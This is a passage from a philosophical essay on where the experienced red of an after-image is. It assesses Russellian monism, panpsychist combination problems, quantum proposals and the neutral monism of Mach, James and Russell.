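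Other Russellian monists say that the hidden properties are something unknown that makes up experience when suitably arranged, but are not themselves experiences or familiar qualities. Chalmers calls such properties protophenomenal. He requires that they not be structural, and that anyone who knew what they were and how they were arranged could deduce the experience. This version is hard to refute, mainly because it has so little content. It resembles the faith Porter met in some of his readers, with the added claim that we know roughly where to look.

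Pautz counts hidden properties of all these sorts as physical, since they obey the laws of physics and occur in rocks as well as brains, but he regards whether to call them physical as a question about words. Panpsychism is not physical monism by Mørch's definition, because it makes consciousness fundamental, but the other versions might be.

### Is the experience identical with the hidden properties?

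In the pixel world, having a yellow face is just having yellow pixels in a certain arrangement. A *reductive* Russellian monist similarly holds that experiencing red is just having parts with the right hidden properties, arranged to form a certain brain state. Pautz calls this property B+, and uses B for the same brain state whatever hidden properties its parts have. He finds the reductive view attractively simple but raises three problems for it.

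Pautz explains the reference problem with an imaginary twin of Russell, who matches him in every measurable respect but has the wrong hidden properties and so no experience. Russell looks at a tomato and says, "I have this experience but you do not." His statement is true only if "this experience" refers to B+, which the twin lacks, and not to B, which the twin has. But B and B+ are equally involved in causing Russell's words. Pautz compares this to a philosopher's claim that real rocks need the right hidden properties, so that some things that pass every test for being a rock are only "fool's rocks". It is hard to see how the word "rock" could have acquired such a demanding meaning. The Russellian monist can reply that Russell is directly acquainted with B+, but she must then say what acquaintance consists of, using only particles, their arrangement and their hidden properties.

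The problem about representation arises because a hallucination can present something red and round when nothing of the kind is there. This suggests that an experience relates a person to redness and roundness. The properties that underlie mass and charge mostly belong to single particles, and Pautz cannot see how to construct this relation from them. Dretske and Tye explain the relation by what normally causes the brain state, but Russellian monists can't easily borrow their account. We can conceive of the same causes without any experience, and arguments of that sort persuaded Russellian monists to reject ordinary physicalism.

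Pautz's remaining problem also depends on what we can conceive. We can conceive of a soul that has no parts but has an experience just like Russell's. If such a soul is possible, having the experience can't consist in having parts arranged in a certain way.

A *primitivist* Russellian monist avoids these problems by saying that the experience is a further, irreducible property, which the hidden properties make necessary when arranged in the right way. G. E. Moore thought of goodness in a similar way, as a simple property that things have because of their other properties. But the primitivist needs basic laws to connect each arrangement with its experience, just as many as a dualist needs. The main difference is that the primitivist says the laws could not have been otherwise. Carbon and hydrogen atoms bonded in the right way form butane without any special law, so experience would still be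 a glaring exception in nature, and the view brings back the nomological danglers.

A reductive Russellian monist could stop arguing from what we can conceive. She could then use Dretske and Tye's account of representation and deny that souls without parts are possible, which would leave only the problem about reference. But she would give up the main reason for preferring her view to the ordinary identity theory. Pautz claims only that there is no strong argument for Russellian monism, not that he has shown it to be false.

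### Billions of events and one smooth red

In the pixel world, it is easy to build large things out of small ones, because a yellow face is just a lot of yellow side by side. In 1890 William James explained why feelings might be different. If we pack a hundred feelings together as closely as we can, each remains shut up in itself. A hundred-and-first feeling might then appear, but nobody could have deduced it from the others. Philosophers now call this the combination problem.

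Grover Maxwell and Michael Lockwood, who both developed Russell's ideas, worried about a form of the problem Sellars had raised with his pink ice cube. *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion* (Roelofs 2020) quotes them both. Maxwell asked in 1978 how a smooth expanse of red could involve "particulate, discontinuous affairs" such as the movements of electrons and ions. Lockwood asked the same about hearing in 1993. Hearing even a simple sound involves changes of electrical potential in billions of neurons, and he wondered how all the gaps and irregularities come to be "glossed over".

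An identity theorist can say that an experience may seem smooth without being smooth. Russellian monists can't say this so easily if they have argued that experience shows us its own nature. For panpsychists, Roelofs sets out the difficulty roughly like this:

1. If tiny experiences make up human experience, it is always particulate, meaning that it has a very large number of parts that differ sharply from one another.
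2. Human experience often appears to be smooth.
3. Experience can't appear to be a way that it isn't.
4. Nothing is both smooth and particulate.
5. So tiny experiences do not make up human experience.

The brain is particulate in the relevant sense even if the world ultimately consists of fields rather than particles, because a potassium ion still differs sharply from the empty space next to it.

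Roelofs keeps a version of the third premise but rejects the second. Roelofs thinks that experience never misleads us in the way that a straight stick half in water keeps looking bent however long we think about it. But we can misjudge experience, just as we can think a speech beautiful and then find it sugary on reflection. We judge experience to be smooth because its parts are *confused*, meaning that we can't attend to one without attending to the others. For example, a novice and an expert may have all the same taste experiences when they drink coffee, though the novice can't pick out the bitterness from the aroma. The rest of the brain can respond to whether a neuron fires, but not to what each ion did while it was firing, so the experiences that go with the ions would blend together.

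A physicalist might ask why she can't equally say that neurons make up the red and that we fail to notice. Roelofs answers with a comparison from geometry. To work out that squares divide into triangles, a person has to know what both shapes are. We know what red is like and what the properties in physics textbooks are, so we can see that those properties don't add up to red. We don't know what an electron's experience is like, so we can't tell whether it could help make up red.

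This makes panpsychism consistent, but the coffee example also shows how little evidence there is for it. An expert can teach the novice to find the bitterness, which is good reason to think it was there before. Nobody can teach us to find the experience of an ion, although Roelofs allows that advanced technology might someday make this possible. Until then, we can't tell a blend of a trillion experiences from an experience that has no parts. The coffee drinker's tastes also belong to one person from the start, whereas James wanted to know how separate feelings could come to belong to one person.

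### Every hue from a handful of ingredients

Even if the hidden properties can blend, there seem to be too few of them. The basic particles differ in only a handful of properties, such as mass, charge and spin, so there should be only a handful of hidden properties too. Russellian monists have to get every shade of red from these, as well as the taste of mint, the pain of toothache and whatever bats experience. The yellow of the pixel people's faces was already in the pixels, but Pautz points out that many of the qualities we experience can't be among the basic ones, because there are too many of them. He also points out that we have no idea how anyone could deduce a quality from others that are quite unlike it.

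A television screen can show a yellow lemon using red, green and blue pixels, without any part of the screen giving off yellow light. The red and green light together affect the viewer's cones much as yellow light would, so the mixing happens in the viewer. The analogy doesn't apply to the brain, because there is no viewer inside it looking at the particles.

Another objection, from Philip Goff, is that if all qualities were blends of the same few ingredients, any two would have something in common, but he thinks that red and the taste of mint have nothing in common. Sam Coleman replies that they may have something in common that we haven't noticed. What we call taste is already partly smell, and he thinks it must be possible to pass from tastes to sounds and from sounds to colours in tiny steps, as we can pass from red to orange. Roelofs considers this bold but not obviously false, and adds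 that a magnet's north and south poles both come from the same particles, because every particle has two poles of its own. Red and the taste of mint might likewise come from different aspects of the same ingredients. Roelofs admits that this could explain a few pairs of unlike qualities but not a hundred, because the ingredients would need an implausible amount of structure.

Colour is a problem for the blending view even without the mint example. Most people can find something reddish and something yellowish in orange, but they find no other colour in the purest red. A Russellian monist who thinks that red is a blend must say that we fail to notice any of its ingredients.

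Pautz also compares a person having vivid experiences with an unconscious one. Russellian monists think that structure alone can't explain this difference, and that the hidden properties would explain it if we knew them. But the two brains have the same hidden properties, because they are made of the same kinds of particles. A Russellian monist could answer that the same yellow pixels can form a face or lie scattered at random. But scattered pixels are still yellow, so by analogy the unconscious person's brain would still be full of tiny experiences or unexperienced colours, and only their arrangement would differ.

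### Would quantum mechanics help?

James assumed that a collection of feelings is just each feeling separately. In quantum mechanics, a collection of particles often isn't like that. Gambini and Pullin (2024), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem*, use the example of two electrons, each of which turns out to be spinning "up" or "down" when somebody measures it. The pair can be in the state

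ψ = (1/√2)(up₁ down₂ − down₁ up₂)

or in the same state with a plus sign in place of the minus. Either way, each electron on its own gives "up" half the time and "down" half the time, whichever direction we measure, so no measurement on a single electron can tell us which state the pair is in. But the total spin of the pair is zero with the minus sign and not with the plus sign. Physicists say that the electrons are entangled. The pair has a definite property that does not follow from the states of the two electrons taken separately.

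The physicists Gambini and Pullin think this answers the grain problem, because an entangled system in the brain could have a single quality that contains no trace of the qualities of its parts. They think it also answers the worry about too few ingredients, because n entangled spins have 2ⁿ independent states. For 300 spins, this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

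Entanglement shows that James's picture of separate parts is not true of everything. The argument from the number of possible states is much weaker. Three hundred ordinary light switches also have 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, and this gives us no reason to expect a new colour for each one. The states of the spins differ structurally, in ways we can write down as numbers, and nothing in the equations connects any of them with red. Gambini and Pullin accept that experience would be strongly emergent on their view, so they give up the great advantage of the pixel world, where anyone who knew about the pixels could see why the faces were yellow.

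Porter came to a quantum view by thinking about the unity of experience. In *Consciousness*, he argues that blue always occurs as part of a larger experience. If some part of physics already describes blue, some part of it must also describe whole experiences. A collection of separate particles seems the wrong kind of thing to be such a whole, and Porter had already suggested that a conscious self is a single entangled system in the brain. If he is right, neuroscientists should eventually find a large entangled system that lasts long enough to affect what people do, but nobody has found one so far.

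There is good reason to doubt that anybody will. When particles interact with their surroundings, the effects of entanglement quickly become undetectable, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that decoherence in the brain would take less than a ten-trillionth of a second, whereas neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Gambini and Pullin reply with a model by the physicist Matthew Fisher. The spins of phosphorus nuclei interact only weakly with their surroundings, and Fisher proposed that they could stay entangled for a long time inside small molecular clusters. Some of these clusters would enter different neurons, break up and make the neurons fire, producing correlations between distant neurons that ordinary signals can't explain.

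Gambini and Pullin offer indirect evidence for the model. They report that lithium-7 slowed rats down mentally while lithium-6 improved their performance, although the two forms of lithium have the same chemistry. The spin of a lithium-6 nucleus keeps its quantum state for minutes, while the spin of a lithium-7 nucleus keeps it for only seconds, so they suspect that spin causes the difference in the rats. However, a lithium-7 atom is also about a sixth heavier, which can slightly change how fast it moves and reacts. Even if spin is the cause, the experiment would show that nuclei can affect how rats behave, but not that an entangled system has a colour.

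Pearce, in *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, accepts that decoherence is extremely fast. He proposes that an experience is a superposition (a quantum state that combines several alternatives) of the neurons that process colour, shape and movement. Each superposition lasts less than a femtosecond, which is a thousandth of a trillionth of a second. Pearce thinks that the neurons form a single physical state for this instant, and that this is why we experience whole objects instead of loose colours and shapes. He attributes the variety of experience to the many values that quantum fields can take. He predicts that an interferometer, an instrument that detects the combined effect of the alternatives, will find signs of these superpositions in networks of neurons in the laboratory. However, he thinks convincing proof will require the next generation of instruments.

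Pearce deserves credit for describing a test and saying that a breakdown of superposition in the brain would refute him. But a positive result would show less than he hopes, because physicists who share his assumption of unmodified standard quantum mechanics already expect very brief superpositions in all kinds of matter. Finding them in neurons would not show that they are experiences. The grain problem would also arise in time as well as in space, because a reddish patch that lasts five seconds would consist of more than five quadrillion successive states.

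### What about the shape and the wall?

Even if one of these views succeeds and something in the woman's brain has exactly the red of her after-image, the after-image's roundness is still unexplained. A pixel person's face has its shape because the pixels lie in that shape. The red matter in the woman's brain would lie wherever the active cells are, so it need not be round, any more than the red that Broad's laws would produce. The hidden properties can't make it round, because its shape depends on how the cells are arranged, which physiologists already describe.

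A Russellian monist could look for the roundness in the causal relations among the cells, as integrated information theorists do. But causal relations are structural, so any physical monist can appeal to them, and the hidden properties contribute nothing. She could say instead that the experience *represents* something round, as Pautz thinks it must when a person hallucinates a tomato. Critics will then ask why the brain can represent a round thing without containing one, but can't do the same for a red thing. She can only answer that red seems to be present in experience in a way that requires something to be red, which representationalists already deny.

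The idea that redness is what some brain matter is in itself explains location no better than shape. According to Pessoa, when we see a patch of colour we directly observe a region of our own brain, so the woman is wrong about where the patch is. Feigl instead said that a patch of colour is where we see it, in a space that belongs to experience. This is close to Russell's idea that there are two kinds of place.

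The most natural view for a Russellian monist is probably that the red really occurs in the brain, while the roundness and the place on the wall are only represented. This fits the intuition that red is intrinsic and location is relational. But the woman experiences a single thing that is both red and round. On this mixed view there is no such thing, because the red matter in her brain isn't round and the round patch on the wall doesn't exist.

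## What if the basic stuff is neither mental nor physical?

Neutral monists can keep the red and the roundness together in one thing. They think the puzzle comes from assuming that the reddish patch must be either mental or physical in itself. On their view, the patch is a basic element of the world that counts as part of a mind or a physical object only because of its relations to other elements. Similarly, a letter in a crossword can belong to both an across word and a down word without being an across letter or a down letter in itself.

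If neutral monists are right, people who look for red in the brain have started in the wrong place. These people assume that matter is basic and ask where in it red could be. Neutral monists think that matter is itself a grouping of elements, and that red is one of those elements.

### Mach's coloured ball

In *The Analysis of Sensations* (1886), the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach wanted physicists and psychologists to share a way of describing things. One of his examples is a white ball that turns yellow in front of a sodium lamp and red in front of a lithium lamp. Someone who studies how the colour varies with the lamp is doing physics. The ball also turns yellow for a person who has taken santonin, an old worm medicine that affects colour vision, and someone who studies that change is doing physiology or psychology. Mach thought both researchers were studying a colour and differed only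 in what they related it to.

Mach called colours, sounds and pressures "elements", and even spaces and times. A body such as the ball is a fairly stable group of elements, and a person's self is another group, which includes her memories, moods and decisions. An element counts as a sensation only insofar as it depends on somebody's body. The reddish patch depends on the light from the wall, since it would look different on a blue wall, and it also depends on the woman's retina. A physicist can study the first relation and a psychologist the second, and Mach saw no further question about whether the patch is really mental or physical.

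Mach once heard people seriously discuss how the perception of a large tree could fit into a man's little head. He thought this was a problem only for someone who imagines sensations as things inside the brain. His drawing of what he saw while lying on his sofa with his right eye shut shows the room framed by his eyebrow, nose and moustache. In a person's own experience, her head is part of the same scene as the tree and does not contain that scene. The woman's reddish patch is beside the light switch, and her nose is at the edge of the view. A surgeon who opens her skull can only add the patch in thought. Mach said we should think of other people's sensations as attached to their brains causally, not spatially.

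### One room in two histories

James (1912), in *Essays in Radical Empiricism*, asked his reader to consider the room he was sitting in. It seems to be in two places at once, out in space and in the reader's mind. James compared this to a single point that is on two lines because they cross there. One line is the history of the house. Carpenters built the room, it has stood for thirty years, and it would take something like an earthquake or a gang of men to destroy it. The other line is the reader's life, in which the room may have begun a minute ago and will end when he shuts his eyes. James thought that all this could be true of one item, a piece of what he called "pure experience", because each statement is about the item's place on one of the two lines.

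Other philosophers thought that an experience had two ingredients, a content such as blue and a consciousness of it, much as paint consists of pigment and oil. James used paint to make a different point. A pot of paint in a shop is something for sale. On a canvas, with other paints around it, the same paint represents part of a scene, although no ingredient has been added to it.

James also considered an objection much like the puzzle about the after-image. A thing can be red, hard or heavy, "but who ever heard of a red, hard or heavy thought?" If the same item is both a thing and a thought, it seems both to have these qualities and to lack them. He replied that the item has them in both groups, but people usually apply the words only where the qualities have their normal effects. A real fire burns sticks, but an imagined fire burns them only if the person imagining it wants it to. An imagined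 triangle is pointed, but its points can't wound anybody. On this view, the after-image is red, but we hesitate to say so because it doesn't behave like other red things. It throws no reddish light on the ceiling, and nobody else can see it.

This is a good explanation of why we hesitate, but it doesn't show that the imagined triangle really has points. A representationalist will say that the person only represents something pointed. James believed that an adequate mental picture of a foot-rule must have all the foot-rule's extension, but a map can be adequate without being as large as the country.

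### Russell's photographs of the stars

Bertrand Russell came to neutral monism later. In 1914 he still thought that a sensation of red was a person's mental awareness of a physical red patch. But he could find nothing in experience corresponding to the person who is aware, and he came to regard this subject as a fiction suggested by grammar. Without a subject, he saw no way to distinguish the sensation from the patch. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he concluded that the sensation "simply is that patch of colour". He held that mind and matter both come from something more primitive, which he compared to a common ancestor.

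Russell explained the two groupings with photographs of the night sky. A photographic plate records many stars at once, so something connected with each of those stars must be happening where the plate is. He called these happenings "appearances", although nobody need be there to see them. We can picture a table with a row for every place and a column for every object, where each cell contains the appearance of that object at that place. Each row is a view of the world from one place, and each column is a physical object. A star consists of its appearances, as a choir consists of its singers, and there is no further star behind them. A mind is roughly a row at a place where there is a brain, together with the earlier and later rows that memory and habit connect to it.

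The reddish patch belongs in the woman's row, but its column is less obvious. Russell counted fog, blue spectacles, and a person's own eyes and nerves as parts of the medium between an object and the place where it appears. The adapted cones in her retina are like tinted glass over one small part of her view, and the patch is what Russell called an irregular appearance of the white wall. He said that an irregular appearance need not resemble the regular ones. Strictly, though, he excluded irregular appearances from the group that makes up the object, so the red is not part of the wall. A physicist could still, in principle, predict that it would occur from facts about the wall, the light and her eyes.

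### Where is the patch?

Russell had already developed a theory of place in a 1914 essay included in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*. He began with the fact that no two people see exactly the same thing. Each person's view has a private space, in which one patch of colour can be to the left of another. Russell thought we can define a place only by the things in it or around it, so no place in one person's private space is also in another's. A penny can look round to one person and elliptical to another without contradiction, because the round patch and the elliptical patch are in different places.

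We can then arrange the views themselves in a space where each whole view is a single point. Russell lined up all the views in which the penny looks circular, in order of how large it looks. He did the same with the views in which it looks like a thin strip. All the lines lead to one point, which he defined as the place where the penny is.

The result is a world of six dimensions, three for the position of a view and three for positions within it. Suppose the woman's eyes are 2 metres from the wall, 3 metres from the door and 1.6 metres above the floor. Those numbers give the position of her view. Three more give the patch's position within it, which is how far left or right it is, how far up or down, and how far away it looks. If her brother stands beside her, the first three numbers are slightly different for him, and no reddish patch appears in his view. Russell thought people confuse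 the two sets of positions because they constantly match them up without noticing.

The question of where the patch is now has three answers:

- In her private space, it is beside the light switch, or more exactly beside her appearance of the switch. This is not an illusion. Russell said that even the objects in a dream are "there" in this sense, and that they fail only to match up with other people's private spaces.
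- The place *from which* it appears is the position of her view. We can work out where her head is from the way it appears in various views, and her own view turns out to be inside it. In this sense the patch is in her head.
- The place *at which* it appears is the place of the object it is an appearance of. If the patch is an irregular appearance of the wall, that place is on the wall.

However, the after-image is not an object with its own place on the wall. It always covers the same angle, whereas a real red disc would cover a larger angle as she walked towards it. So we can't arrange her views of the after-image in lines that lead to the place where it is, the way Russell arranged views of the penny.

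His distinction also explains why the surgeon finds nothing. In 1921 Russell said that the appearances *of* a brain from various places make up the brain, while the appearances of other things *at* the brain make up the mind. The surgeon sees only appearances of the first kind. Similarly, the view from a tower is at the tower, in the sense that a person has to go there to see it, but a builder who takes the tower apart won't find the view among the stones.

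Russell could therefore accept the argument from Leibniz's law, including its conclusion that the after-image is not a brain state. He would deny only that this makes the after-image non-physical. One premise of Lycan's argument about Bertie is that nothing inside Bertie's head is both physical and green. On Russell's theory, no appearances of Bertie's head are both physical and green, but some that occur at his head are.

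The drawback is that the experience isn't a brain state either, because Russell identified the experience with the patch. That makes it hard to see how the red could make the woman say "reddish". Physiologists explain her remark by what happens in her brain, and Russell allowed that even habit and memory might turn out to depend on nervous tissue that obeys the laws of physics. If the brain is one group and the red belongs to another, the red seems to have no effect on what she says, as epiphenomenalists believe. Russell could avoid this by counting the red among the things that make up the brain, as he did six years later in *The Analysis of Matter*. But then he would again have to explain how something spread over an irregular region of the brain can be round.

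### A second space, or no inner space at all

Russell's private spaces consist only of relations among the things a person experiences. C. D. Broad considered a more literal idea in *Scientific Thought* (1923). He argued that coloured patches could not have places in the space of physics, but that this space and a person's visual field might both be slices of a larger whole with more than three dimensions. Two three-dimensional spaces could lie side by side in such a whole, just as two sheets of paper can lie parallel in a room so that no line drawn on one reaches the other.

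J. R. Smythies, the neuroscientist who objected to Smart over how people learn words for sense-data, took Broad's suggestion seriously. From the 1950s onwards, he argued that a person's visual field is a real, extended thing in a space of its own, and that events in the brain affect it. The after-image could then be red, round and in a definite place, but a surgeon would never come across it because his instruments are in a different space.

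However, the brain must then act on the second space according to laws that no physicist has discovered. These laws look just like Feigl's nomological danglers, except that they also involve extra geometry. If the patch also acts on the brain, some ions must move without a sufficient cause in ordinary space. Russell doesn't need causes that cross between spaces, because on his account the woman's view is what appears at a place in the ordinary physical world, even though it takes six numbers to describe where everything is.

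The psychologist Max Velmans, who set out his "reflexive monism" in *Understanding Consciousness* (2000), holds instead that experiences are generally where they seem to be. On his view, when someone looks at a cat in the garden, light reaches her eyes, her brain processes the signals, and the result is an experienced cat out in the garden. Only the experience's neural causes and correlates are in her brain, though nothing physical travels back out of her head. Velmans thinks that an experience and its neural correlate are one process that we know in two ways, from the first-person and third-person points of view. His view treats location much as Mach did, though it is not quite neutral monism.

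Velmans holds that the patch really is on the wall. If he means only that the woman experiences it there, representationalists agree with him. If he means that something is literally there, the wall has acquired something that no instrument would detect. Velmans can answer that instruments detect only the third-person side of the process. But that side is inside her skull, so he seems to be putting a single process in two places several feet apart. He could probably avoid this by borrowing Russell's distinction between the place at which something appears and the place from which it appears.

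### A colour that belongs to only one group

James's room is part of the history of a house as well as the history of a reader. The after-image seems to be part of only the woman's history. If an element is neutral because it belongs to both kinds of history, her red must be purely mental, which leaves the original puzzle unsolved.

The reply depends on what "neutral" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism* (2005) distinguishes five meanings. An element might be neutral because:

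1. it is neither mental nor physical in itself
2. it actually belongs to both a mental and a physical group
3. it could belong to both
4. both mental and physical laws apply to it
5. it is both mental and physical in itself

The after-image is a counterexample only in the second sense. According to the encyclopedia, Mach, James and Russell accepted the first sense and rejected the second. On their view, the red is neutral because of what it is like in itself, and would still be neutral if it belonged to no group.

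Russell also used the fourth sense, which created a problem for his theory. In 1921 he said that we may call something purely mental if only psychological laws apply to it. Critics such as the philosopher David Bostock have concluded that his theory was never properly neutral or monistic. Their complaint is fair for mental images, which Russell thought might follow only laws of habit and memory. It doesn't apply to the after-image, because the laws of optics and chemistry explain why the woman's adapted cones respond as they do.

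The American philosopher Edwin Holt, in *The Place of Illusory Experience in a Realistic World* (1912), went through many supposed illusions and found a physical parallel for each. He compared double vision to a stereoscopic camera, which records two images, and noted that a thermometer that has been on ice registers a bowl of water as warm. He compared negative after-images with photographic negatives. To explain after-images in complementary colours, he suggested that the cones might resonate to pairs of light waves, much as a wireless mast tuned to one wavelength is automatically tuned to a second. He thought this likely partly because nobody had found a light-sensitive pigment in the cones. Physiologists have since found such pigments, so his mechanism was wrong, but he was right that the after-image results from an ordinary physical process in the eye.

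Holt admitted that hallucinations with no stimulus are harder to explain. Russell said that when a banging door makes a sleeper dream of a naval battle, the whole dream is an appearance of the door banging. By the same reasoning, when surgeons make a patient see a flash by stimulating her cortex, the flash is an appearance of the electrode. Russell can say this consistently, but then calling something an appearance of an object means little more than that the object helped to cause it.

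### Are the elements mental after all?

Mach often called his elements sensations, and James called his pure experience. Many readers have suspected that neutral monism is really idealism, or else phenomenalism, the view that physical objects consist of nothing but actual and possible experiences. The encyclopedia's list of critics who have made this charge includes Lenin in 1909, A. J. Ayer in 1971 and David Chalmers in 1996. (Ayer also appears among the neutral monists in the list that Westphal (2016), in *Neutral Monism*, gives of the view's supporters.)

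Mach was partly to blame for being read as a phenomenalist, because he wrote that it was correct to say that "the world consists only of our sensations". But he also wrote that an element, such as a colour or a sound, is a sensation only in its relation to a body, and that he used the word "sensation" because people were used to thinking of colours and sounds that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Mach* reports that recent scholars have challenged the old view of him as a straightforward phenomenalist.

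The critics can restate the charge without relying on Mach's choice of words. Neutral monists count the red of experience among their elements, but people have only ever come across that red by experiencing it, so we have no example of it existing unexperienced. We would still lack one if unexperienced red were everywhere, because any red we came across would be experienced. So the critics haven't shown that red is mental, though neutral monists haven't shown that it isn't.

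Neutral monists have more difficulty with pain than with colour, because a pain that nobody feels is much harder to imagine than a colour that nobody sees. Yet Mach held that pain and pleasure could "justly be termed sensations", which made them elements like colours. A neutral monist could say that the element is only the burning or throbbing quality, and that it becomes a pain when it joins a group that includes dislike and a wish to escape. But some people will feel that this quality could not be anything like a pain outside the group.

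### Who is aware of the red?

Even if the red patch exists and is not mental in itself, the woman still has to experience it, and her awareness of it seems to be more than its membership in a group.

Neutral monists deny that awareness is a further ingredient of experience. James quoted a philosopher who found that when he tried to examine the sensation of blue, he could see only the blue, as if the consciousness of it were transparent. The philosopher still believed that anyone who looked attentively could find this consciousness, but James concluded that there was nothing to find. Mach thought that the question "Who experiences it?" came from an old habit of putting every element inside an unanalysed self. He agreed with the eighteenth-century scientist Georg Lichtenberg that we should say "It thinks", as we say "It lightens".

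Russell held that a photographic plate also has a view of the world, so he had to explain how a person differs from a camera. He answered that appearances at a brain leave memories, form habits and call up images, and are affected by past experience. On his view, being experienced consists in having these kinds of causes and effects.

This seems too broad, since it would include the red light that makes a daydreaming driver brake out of habit. Russell could require richer connections, for instance that the driver be able to remember the light a moment later. But the more his account relies on such connections, the closer it comes to a functional account of awareness, which any physical monist could adopt. The red contributes only its colour to that account.

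In 1914 Russell compared a patch that someone comes to experience with a man who becomes a husband. The man enters a new relation and need not change in himself. Russell still believed then in a subject who was aware of the patch, but the comparison also suits his later theory. Being a husband clearly depends on relations, but it is much less natural to say that whether somebody is in agony depends on how a quality is related to other things, with no difference in the quality itself. Opponents of neutral monism will say that it leaves out something between the quality and the person who suffers from it. James and Russell would reply that they have looked for it and found nothing. That is some evidence, but not much if awareness is the sort of thing we would fail to notice even when we looked for it.

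### What is there when nobody is looking?

If the only elements are those that somebody experiences, the wall stops existing when everyone leaves the room, and there was no universe before there were animals. Neutral monists therefore usually add elements that no one experiences. Russell did so on grounds of continuity. If a man sits down between two other people, his view of the room is intermediate between theirs. It is natural to suppose that the room already had some appearance from his chair before he sat down, since a camera there would have recorded something.

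But nobody can find out what these unexperienced appearances are like. Russell admitted that we know what happens when starlight arrives somewhere only if it reaches a brain through an eye. In 1914 he hoped that unexperienced appearances might be scaffolding that philosophers could later remove. In 1921 he said that, as a matter of pure theory, belief in anything outside his own life was "a prejudice, not a well-grounded theory", though he intended to keep believing it.

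Neutral monists go beyond what they have experienced, but so does everyone who believes in the far side of the moon. Their theory was especially attractive, though, because it seemed to build the world from familiar things such as red and hardness. If nearly all the elements are unfamiliar, we no longer know that the rest of the world is made of anything like red. The theory is also less economical than it looks. It has only one kind of basic thing, but it needs a million appearances for a thousand stars that each appear at a thousand places. Russell would prefer these extra appearances, which are of a kind we already know, to a few objects of an unknown kind. That is reasonable, but less so if we don't know what most of the appearances are like.

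### Is neutral monism a kind of physical monism?

Neutral monists believe in one kind of basic reality and don't make minds fundamental. Some of them have sounded like physical monists. In 1914 Russell used "physical" for the things physics deals with, "whatever their nature may prove to be". He counted patches of colour as part of the physical world that year and again in 1921. The philosopher Gregory Landini counts Russell as both a neutral monist and a physicalist. He thinks all of Russell's basic elements are physical, and neutral in the sense that they could be parts of either minds or bodies.

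But under such a generous definition, the word "physical" excludes very little. Physical monism says that physics describes the one kind of reality there is. Neutral monists say that physicists describe how certain groups of elements behave, and that matter is one of those groups. They accept red as a basic quality, though it doesn't appear in any physical description. Russell wrote in 1921 that taking physics as the most fundamental science isn't materialism if physics doesn't assume that matter exists. Traditional neutral monism is therefore a rival to physical monism, although its supporters need not dispute any result in physics.

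Some recent philosophers have tried to improve neutral monism. Erik Banks suggested in 2014 that an experience of blue and the firing of neurons are events that come from the same natural powers, and that people wrongly put these events in completely different categories. The Stanford entry describes this picture as attractive but raises the question of what makes such events neutral. Carpenter (2018), in *Neutral Monism Against the Qualiophiles*, defends what he calls a "watered down" panpsychism, which combines direct experience of reality with the reduction of minds to physics. He reduces consciousness to a bare, indeterminate presence, which may avoid some of panpsychism's difficulties, but a presence with no definite qualities doesn't explain where the red is.

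In *Neutral Monism Beyond Russell*, Schon (2023) raises a dilemma for neutral monists who hope to reduce phenomenal properties to something neutral. If these properties can't be reduced to anything else, the project fails. If they can, there is no reason to reduce them to something neutral rather than something physical. Schon thinks neutral monism can survive if we combine it with conventionalism, roughly the idea that the boundaries between properties depend partly on our conventions.

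The dilemma threatens Mach less, because he never tried to reduce red to anything. He started with red and elements like it, and tried to explain minds and bodies as groups of them. But the dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make the theory more respectable by replacing the colours with neutral events that physicists can fully describe, because that person has become a physical monist and still has to say where the red is.
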